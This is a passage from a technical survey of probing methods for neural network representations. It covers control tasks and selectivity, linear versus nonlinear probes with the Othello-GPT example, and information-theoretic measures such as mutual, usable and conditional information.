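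An untrained network run on ELMo's word embeddings strengthens their case. A probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, just below the second layer's score, but its selectivity was only 20.6. The probe on the untrained network could rely much more on recognizing words, so the similar accuracies don't show that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

This argument shows that the first layer's lead in accuracy is ambiguous, but it doesn't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second, so the second layer's whole advantage in selectivity comes from its probe doing worse on the control task. A layer can gain selectivity simply because it retains less information about which word it is processing. The second layer also isn't always more selective.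 On the syntax-tree task, the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

### Where selectivity misleads

Control tasks work best when the labels belong to words, because they rely on the same word types appearing in both training and test data. Sentences rarely repeat, so there is no obvious sentence-level equivalent, and Belinkov considers it unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of whole sentences.

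Control tasks also add little when the training and test data share no words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and tested them only on words and tokens absent from the training data. The paper argues that control tasks don't apply here. This follows from the formula for the ceiling, because when s = 0, no probe can beat guessing on a control task, however expressive it is. The split already prevents the probe from succeeding by memorizing words, as it did in Conneau and colleagues' tasks on tense and number.

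Selectivity can inflate a result when the control probe's score is negative. Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict statistics of word sequences, such as the probability of a word given the one before it, and used different sequences for training and testing. Their control probes had a negative R², so subtracting it made the selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

They found the opposite problem with a word's depth in the syntax tree and its distance from the word it depends on. Both properties depend heavily on the sentence, while the random labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations. Selectivity was negative at all 19 checkpoints in two language models, meaning that this probe could memorize a label for each word more easily than it could predict the real one. Yet selectivity rose steadily as the models trained, so activations may still encode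 a property when its selectivity is negative.

A deeper objection concerns what control accuracy measures. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that since the labels are random, the representation can't contain them, and only the probe can learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which this reasoning fails. Instead of attaching a separate probe to the language model GPT-2, they put a learned sequence of vectors in front of the text and had GPT-2 itself predict the label. They compared this method with a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer, on both a trained GPT-2 and one with random weights. Accuracies are in percent:

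| Method | Part of speech, trained | Control task, trained | Selectivity, trained | Part of speech, untrained | Control task, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the untrained network, prompting hardly beat the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. By that standard it learns the least by itself of the three methods, yet it has the worst selectivity. The two measures disagree because most of prompting's control accuracy depended on the trained network, not on the method's own ability to memorize. That accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% when Li and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones (last column). The activations don't contain the random tags, but they do contain the identity of each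 word, which training can make easier or harder to use.

Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, and Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison relies on this. A low value can mean that the probe is too expressive, that the activations identify words very clearly, or both. The untrained network is also an imperfect baseline. Li and colleagues note that their method still has parameters to learn, and suggest that it may fail on random weights because it works by steering the network's computation, which is only noise before training. Researchers have since proposed other controls, including codelength, datasets in which the property is useless for the network's task, and control functions, which alter the representation instead of the labels.

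### Controls for token position

The same logic applies when a probe's likely shortcut is something other than the word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning before answering. They took the activation of each token in the written reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which they told the model to answer immediately. They labeled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. Linear probes predicted these labels on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen across 25 reasoning tasks.

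But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by working out a token's position and predicting the success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this:

- For the origin control, they gave all activations at the same position one fixed random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of word types, and a probe can solve it only by identifying the position.
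- For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position kept its true success rate, but the labels no longer matched particular activations.

The origin controls had an average AUROC of 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, so the activations contain some information about position. The within-position controls reached only 0.552 and 0.532. Knowing the success rate at each position therefore helps little, and most of the real probes' performance must come from something else. Selectivity against the within-position control averaged 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, and was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model.

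The weakest result was for Qwen on a task about judging causes. The real probe had an AUROC of 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. The probe's AUROC varied by about 0.05 between parts of the data, so the 0.042 is hardly evidence of selectivity.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves the effect of position in a similar way, by moving whole sequences of labels from one input to another. In a task where the probe had to track whether a count was odd or even, control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, against a position-based baseline of 0.5, while the real probes were almost perfect.

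Such controls rule out only the shortcut they target. For example, a probe on reasoning activations could do well by recognizing easy questions, whose activations recover the answer more often at every position. Shuffling labels within a position also breaks the link between question difficulty and the labels, so the probe's success at recognizing easy questions would count toward its selectivity.

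## Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can learn more kinds of rules than a linear one, so it can find more in the same activations. It is also better at memorizing random labels, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. Researchers therefore disagree about which result to trust when a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails. In a network trained on the board game Othello, nonlinear probes recovered the state of the board while linear probes did poorly. Linear probes also worked once researchers labeled each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

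### The case for linear probes

The usual argument for linear probes is that a classifier's last step is linear. In a transformer, this step is the unembedding, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The argument extends to earlier layers because, apart from a normalization step, each part of a layer also begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix of weights. If a probe can read a property with a weighted sum, a neuron in the next layer could do the same.

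The network also applies nonlinear functions to weighted sums. Suppose two entries of an activation, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and a property holds when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum can separate (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two neurons that compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a) can, because their outputs add up to 1 when the property holds and to 0 otherwise.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, produced a network that uses information a linear probe misses. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too.

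The other argument for linear probes is that a weak probe can't compute a complex property itself. Finding a verb's subject, for example, takes several steps of computation. If a probe can identify the subject from a weighted sum of the network's activations, the network has presumably done those steps already. This assumes that a linear probe is weak, which depends on how many activations it receives.

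### How much a linear probe can memorize

A linear probe on activations with d entries has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights in w and the constant b. To give n training examples any desired scores y₁, …, yₙ, it must solve the n equations w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ. These equations always have a solution if n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries, a common size in language models, can therefore fit any labeling of up to 4,097 such examples, including random labels.

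For larger n, a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of yes-or-no labelings that a linear probe can fit:

C(n, d) = 2 [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d) ]

A set of n examples has 2ⁿ possible labelings. In a plane (d = 2), the probe can fit all 8 labelings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labelings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two it can't fit are the property of a and b described above and its opposite. When the representation has 4,096 entries, the probe can fit exactly half of all labelings of 8,194 examples, and the share falls quickly toward zero as more examples are added.

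A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence when the probe has more weights than examples, and only held-out scores count.

### The case for stronger probes

Training does not require a network's middle layers to make a property linearly readable. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites this as an objection to relying on simple probes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists known cases of other arrangements: recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric shells, and language models that place the days of the week on a circle.

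Hewitt and Liang warned that an expressive probe may learn the property by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argue that contextual activations normally contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. If so, a researcher who always picks the most accurate probe learns about the sentence but nothing about the representation. The choice of probe may matter less when researchers only want to compare representations. Belinkov notes that in a few studies more complex probes scored higher but ranked the representations in the same order, although ranking them by selectivity can give a different order.

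### Pareto probing

Pimentel and colleagues propose training many probes and reporting accuracy against complexity, instead of looking for one right probe. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.89. The most complex probe is not Pareto optimal, because the middle one is simpler and more accurate. The other two form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes it in one number. In this example, the hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.69.

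They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads, or by the matrix's nuclear norm, which also reflects the size of the weights. For probes of any kind, they shuffled the training labels token by token and measured how many the probe could memorize. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they measured accuracy on the training data, so this method directly measures the capacity that Cover's theorem describes.

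In part-of-speech tagging for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, context-free word vectors surprisingly beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. A baseline given only the identity of each word also beat BERT in these languages. Looking up each word's label in the training data was already right 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the language. The baseline may also have had an unfair advantage. Pimentel and colleagues trained its word vectors together with the probe, so the vectors could encode information about the labels without adding to the probe's measured complexity.

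They concluded that probing needs harder tasks and turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for the context-free vectors. BERT also scored higher in every other language except Marathi, where it scored 0.25 against 0.27.

A frontier still depends on how the researcher measures complexity. For example, if every activation is doubled, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large. This halves the probe's nuclear norm without making the probe any simpler.

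### The Othello case

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of its own color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the moves played so far. Its training data were 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of squares such as "A4". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

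They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The linear probes' error never fell below 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random network. Adding a hidden layer was thus not enough to recover the board accurately from a random network's activations, and Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

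To test whether the network uses this representation, they edited it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and changed the activation x until the probe reported a black disc there:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss when the altered board is taken as correct, and α is the step size. The update changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed, the reverse of training a probe. They repeated the edit in several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise draw on unedited information from earlier ones. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that can't occur in legal play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

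Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using the labels "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". The best linear probe was 99.6% accurate with the new labels. With the old labels, the best linear probe had reached 75.0% and the best nonlinear one 98.7%.

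The relabeling works because a disc's color depends on both its owner and the current player's color. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc is black when m·s = 1. If the network stores m and s along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but not their product, which has the same pattern as the example with a and b. The probe can still recognize empty squares. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so about 47% of squares are empty on average over a full game. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 74% of the time, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

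Their edits were also simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation in each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, comparable to 0.12 with the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which is further evidence that the network uses this distinction.

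The board representation doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. Late in the game, the network often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few empty squares are left. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions at that stage, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edits.

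The nonlinear probes correctly showed that the activations encode the board state, and the edits based on them worked. But it was wrong to infer a nonlinear representation from the linear probe's poor score, because that probe was trained to predict a property that the network doesn't store in that form. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and the square is the more natural quantity for computing gravity.

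### Linear probes on random networks

Linear probes can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A wide layer with random weights computes many random nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how wide a network must be for this to happen. They drew pairs of numbers, passed each pair through 256 random cosine functions and fed the results to a small network. When the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered the original pair with an R² of almost 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. At that width, the probe's score no longer distinguished random networks from trained ones.

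They call this score the forward R² and propose three further diagnostics:

- Reverse predictivity measures how well the known factors (here the two numbers) linearly predict the activations. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the factors accounts for.
- Spectral concentration measures whether the factors account for the activations' main directions of variation, called principal components. With r factors, it is the average share of the variance in each of the top r components that is linear in the factors.
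- Out-of-distribution generalization measures whether a probe trained under one condition, such as one style of drawing, still works under another.

The reverse R² of the random networks leveled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 for one trained without it, although both had a forward R² of 1.00. Kutluozen and colleagues had expected this difference because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance.

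They then turned to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their test images were computer-drawn scenes of people and animals in two styles, and the factors were the 12 position coordinates. These are the results for DINOv3-B/16, a model trained on images without labels, and for the same architecture with random weights:

| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
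| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Average share of the top 32 components that is linear in the positions | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of predicted and true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of predicted and true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The forward scores differ between the two networks here, so 768 random features are not enough to make probing useless on images. But the gap depends partly on the probe's settings. With a better-chosen weight penalty, the random network's forward R² rose to 0.66.

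A reverse R² of 0.18 has to be compared with its maximum, which for r factors is the share of variance in the top r components. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of this maximum and the random network 5%. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labeled attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, reached 28% to 36%, and their random versions 7% to 11%. All six vision transformers that Kutluozen and colleagues tried on the drawn scenes had a higher reverse R² than their random versions. But on two standard sets of simple images, training raised the forward R² and lowered the reverse R². Positions could also be decoded better from larger DINOv3 models, even though they accounted for less of the variance in those models.

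A low reverse R² rules out only what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, in which the chosen factors account for most of what varies in the activations. Most users of linear probes claim much less than that. If a network stored 100 independent features of equal variance, each along its own direction, the reverse R² for any two of them would be 0.02, even though a linear probe could read both perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose networks to meet their strict standard. Their results mainly challenge the assumption that a direction found by a probe must be one of the main axes along which the network organizes its inputs.

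### Theories of linear readout

The usual explanation for the success of linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers some. The strong version is refuted by counterexamples such as the days of the week, which can be represented as a circle, and the weak version is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues instead propose testing one feature at a time, for a named model, layer and dataset. The feature is linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activations predicts it with an average loss below a stated tolerance. By this definition, Othello-GPT linearly represents whether a piece is "mine" or "yours", but not whether it is "black" or "white".

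Existing proofs that training produces linear representations cover only the last layer, which feeds directly into the unembedding. But probes and edits along linear directions tend to work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem.

Saurez and colleagues offer an explanation based on architecture. They prove that if a linear part of the network, such as the unembedding, can read a feature in every context, the information it reads lies in the same subspace each time. The proof assumes that the feature is linearly readable, so it can't show that a network's features must be linearly readable. Their experiment with modular division illustrates this limit, since the activations lost their linear form when the part that read them was nonlinear.

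*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a layer stores features linearly from the claim that the next layer can read them linearly. The linear representation hypothesis usually combines the two. Both can hold for a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But a next layer with d neurons amounts to only d linear probes, which suggests that layers do more than pick out individual features.

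Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive linear probes from a specific formula for the activations. In their account, a network stores the sequence 2, 1, 7 as a linear transformation of

f₂ ⊗ r₁ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ + f₇ ⊗ r₃

where each f is a vector for a number, each r is a vector for a position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. To find the number in the second position, one multiplies the sum by a vector u with r₂·u = 1 and r₁·u = r₃·u = 0, which leaves only f₁. This is a linear operation, so a linear probe can perform it. Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to the activations of small recurrent networks and of language models with up to 20 billion parameters, and calculated probe weights from it. These probes were about as accurate as ordinary trained ones.

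In two types of recurrent network, neither the calculated probes nor the trained ones could fully recover the numbers at some positions. Yet when Zhang and McCoy replaced the activations with the formula's approximations, the networks produced the right output sequence 99.97% of the time on average. The information was therefore present in a form that the networks could use but the linear probes could not fully read.

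## Mutual information and usable information

Linear and nonlinear probes can disagree about the same activations, so a measure of information that doesn't depend on the probe, such as mutual information, would be useful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that probing should estimate mutual information. They also argued that activations contain as much information about a property as the sentence does. If so, mutual information can't show what the network contributes. Usable information, a later alternative, counts only the information that a specified class of predictors can extract.

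### Entropy and a probe's loss

The entropy of a property Z measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

Ent(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the possible values z, and p(z) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 16 equally common part-of-speech tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. In the English text that Pimentel and colleagues used, some of the 16 tags are much more common than others, so the entropy is lower, at 3.61 bits.

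Ent(Z|H) is the average entropy of Z that remains for someone who knows the activation H. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Z;H) = Ent(Z) − Ent(Z|H)

Researchers can't compute Ent(Z|H) directly, because they don't know the true probability p(z|h) of each label given an activation. A probe provides only an estimate, q(z|h). With logarithms to base 2, its expected cross-entropy loss is

loss = Ent(Z|H) + KL(p‖q)

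where KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose that a token with a certain activation is a noun with probability 0.9, but the probe puts it at 0.7. The true entropy is 0.47 bits, the probe's expected loss is 0.64 bits, and the divergence is the remaining 0.17.

The divergence is never negative, so the loss can't fall below Ent(Z|H), and the probe gives a lower bound:

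I(Z;H) ≥ Ent(Z) − loss

For English parts of speech, the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore contain at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits of entropy in the labels, ignoring error from the finite test set.

### Why activations hold no more than the sentence

From this bound, Pimentel and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Probing is meant to find out how much information activations hold about Z, and mutual information is the natural measure of that.
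2. A lower loss gives a tighter bound. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.
3. Processing can't add information about Z. If a network computes H from the sentence S, then I(Z;H) ≤ I(Z;S).
4. If different sentences never produce the same activation, one can in principle recover S from H. This recovery is also processing, so I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;H).
5. The two quantities are therefore equal, whatever the network has learned.

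A perfect probe would thus measure how much English sentences reveal about parts of speech, which is a property of English rather than BERT.

The fourth step depends on different sentences producing different activations. Pimentel and colleagues considered this a mild assumption because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, although they ignored the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that the assumption holds for transformer language models, both before and after training. They also found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, even though Zhang and Bowman could extract parts of speech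 much more easily from the trained one when labels were scarce.

Most replies accept the proof and reject the first premise. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that if every sentence were represented by its own arbitrary number, those numbers would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations, yet BERT's activations are far more useful. They conclude that probing shouldn't aim to estimate mutual information. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly holds that hidden activations contain no information beyond what is in the full input, and that the task is to find out how the network organizes and potentially uses that information. Pimentel and colleagues themselves acknowledged that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

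They also rejected Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task, since in terms of mutual information there is no difference. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the question by rearranging the formula for the loss:

loss = Ent(Z) − I(Z;H) + KL(p‖q)

They argue that a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes the divergence small. A small divergence isn't enough by itself, because if the mutual information were zero, no probe could have an expected loss below Ent(Z). The formula is more useful for comparing layers. If every layer has the same mutual information, all differences in expected loss come from the divergence, which depends on how closely the probe can approximate the true probabilities.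 Researchers want to measure these differences when they ask how accessible a property is.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates. A control task replaces the labels with random ones, while their control functions keep the labels and remove information from the activation. They replaced each activation H with a vector c(H) that depends only on the word, and so removed the context. The information gain is

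G = I(Z;H) − I(Z;c(H))

To estimate the gain, they trained probes on both representations and subtracted the loss on H from the loss on c(H). They did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes of varying size for each estimate and keeping the one with the best validation loss. With fastText word vectors as the control, the gain for parts of speech was positive in only five languages. It was 0.27 bits in Korean, 0.16 in English and −0.13 in Turkish. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in all eleven languages but never exceeded 0.55 bits, or 12% of the labels' entropy.

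The true gain can't be negative, because H determines c(H). A negative estimate means the probe on BERT was further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText. So although these researchers set out to measure mutual information, their results also depended on how easy it was to learn from each representation.

Zhu and Rudzicz argued that control functions and control tasks are nearly equivalent for choosing a probe. The error of each, measured in cross-entropy, has the form KL(p‖q) − KL(p_c‖q_c), apart from a constant. Here p_c and q_c are the true and estimated probabilities in the control condition. Belinkov also describes the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

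The experiments support this less well than that description suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 settings of part-of-speech probes by selectivity and by information gain. The rank correlation between the two (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They count this as strong agreement because measuring a single criterion once in accuracy and once in cross-entropy gave correlations just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low mean the two criteria will often favor different probes. The proof also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This doesn't hold in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each word determines its random label and the activations encode the word.

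### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a predictor can compute. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy is the lowest expected loss that members of V can reach or approach:

Ent_V(Z|H) = inf E[−log₂ f(z|h)], over all f in V

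Ent_V(Z) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(H→Z) = Ent_V(Z) − Ent_V(Z|H)

V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, for example by setting its weights to zero, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a suitable family of linear regressions, usable information is proportional to R², so the R² of a linear probe is a form of usable information.

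The earlier example of a property that holds when exactly one of two bits is 1 shows how far the two measures can differ. Let the bits A and B be fair and independent, let H = (A, B), and let Z be this property, their exclusive-or. Anyone who knows A and B knows Z, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe gives each input a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + k. Whatever its weights are,

s(0,1) + s(1,0) − s(0,0) − s(1,1) = 0

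The margin m of an input is its score if Z = 1 and minus its score if Z = 0. The equation implies that the four margins average zero. The loss on an input is log₂(1 + e^(−m)), which is convex in m, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A probe that always answers 50% also has a loss of 1 bit, so no linear probe can do better by using the input, and the usable information for linear predictors is 0 bits.

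A linear probe can nonetheless reach 75% accuracy here by classifying three of the four inputs correctly. Since the margins add up to zero, its negative margin on the fourth input must be as large as the other three margins combined, and this error cancels its advantage in cross-entropy. A linear probe's accuracy can thus be above chance even when the linearly usable information is zero.

As described earlier, two neurons in the next layer can make Z readable as a weighted sum. A linear probe with large enough weights can then bring its loss as close to zero as desired, so the usable information has grown from 0 bits to 1 bit, while the mutual information has stayed at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a reader who can't break the code can use only the plain text. Mutual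 information assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't increase when a layer does work that a later reader could in principle do, whereas usable information increases when the layer does work that members of V couldn't do themselves.

Processing can also destroy usable information. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) notes that a one-to-one scrambling of the activations removes usable information but leaves mutual information unchanged.

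Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error. For typical families, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. The bound assumes that the best predictor in V on the available data has been found. For linear probes, this is a convex problem, so an optimizer can reliably find the best predictor, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that there is no such guarantee when V is a family of large language models.

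### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract a baseline probe's score from the score of a probe on an activation, which can hide information that the activation encodes. Suppose an activation encodes only what a word itself doesn't reveal about its part of speech, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on word embeddings would predict part of speech better than a probe on this activation. The difference would be negative, even though the activation encodes the information that the embeddings lack.

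Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline B to both probes. One receives B joined to the activation, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(H→Z | B) = Ent_V(Z|B) − Ent_V(Z|B, H)

With mutual information, this step would make no difference if H determined B, because a perfect probe could recover B from H. A linear probe may not be able to.

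Using linear probes, Hewitt and colleagues compared simple subtraction with conditional probing on ELMo's two recurrent layers. The baseline was ELMo's context-free embedding, and the results are in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
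| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning on the embedding halves the first layer's lead on the 17 tags, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer led because words are easier to recognize there, and these results suggest they were partly right. But the first layer still leads, whereas the second overtook it when they ranked the layers by selectivity.

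The remaining lead is small compared with the likely error. In theory, the conditional value can't be lower than the subtracted value, since a probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline. But for sentiment in the first layer, the conditional value is 0.17 and the subtracted value is 0.18, so at least one of those estimates must be slightly off.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a later, twelve-layer variant of BERT. Simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that what fades is mainly the information already available in the embeddings, while the information missing from them persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the pattern across layers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the method by choosing the baseline according to the scientific question,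 so that it needn't be a layer of the network, and by adding a ceiling based on how well the full input predicts the property.

### Information with limited data

Usable information depends on the best predictor in V, regardless of how many examples a probe needs to find it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) makes the amount of data part of the measure. It treats the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labeled examples. After those examples, the Bayesian mutual information is the agent's expected loss without the activation minus its expected loss with it.

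Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose that two fair coins are independent, but the agent initially believes that they match with probability 2/3. Before seeing the first coin, it gives each side of the second a probability of 1/2 and has an expected loss of 1 bit. After it sees the first coin, its expected loss rises to about 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.085 bits. The agent corrects its belief as it sees more data. In general, as the amount of data grows, the measure approaches mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true probabilities, and usable information otherwise. Codelength also depends on the amount of data, but it keeps growing with the dataset.

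Pimentel and Cotterell plotted learning curves from a single example up to a whole treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels. They used ordinary regularized probes instead of full Bayesian updating. With little data, BERT and similar models gave negative information about English dependency labels because the probes easily overfit their high-dimensional activations, while fastText vectors gave positive information. With more data, ALBERT, a variant of BERT, gave the most information in English. Random word vectors slowly approached fastText on English parts of speech, as expected if both identify each word and differ only in how easily a probe can learn from them.

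### Choosing the family V

Hewitt and colleagues show that a trained probe's cross-entropy on test data is an estimate of Ent_V(Z|H). Choosing V therefore amounts to choosing the kind of probe, so the dispute over linear and nonlinear probes becomes a dispute over V, although the definition makes the choice explicit. Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about the form in which the network encodes a property, so a poor linear score is evidence against that form, not evidence that the property is absent. The theory also explains how a layer can make information more accessible without adding any, and it justifies conditional probing.

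But "usable" means usable by the probes in V, which may have little in common with the computations the network itself performs. Usable information also includes whatever a probe can predict by identifying the word and assigning its usual tag, unless the researcher conditions on the word.

Basing V on the network itself can make the choice less arbitrary. *Represented but Ignored* uses linear classifiers to study how an audio-language model represents prosody (the rhythm and intonation of speech), because the model's own unembedding is linear. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) generalize this idea in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They argue that a probe should have the same architecture as a component in order to measure how much information that component could extract. They built a probe like an attention head and trained its weights to predict which words in a sentence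 depend on which others.

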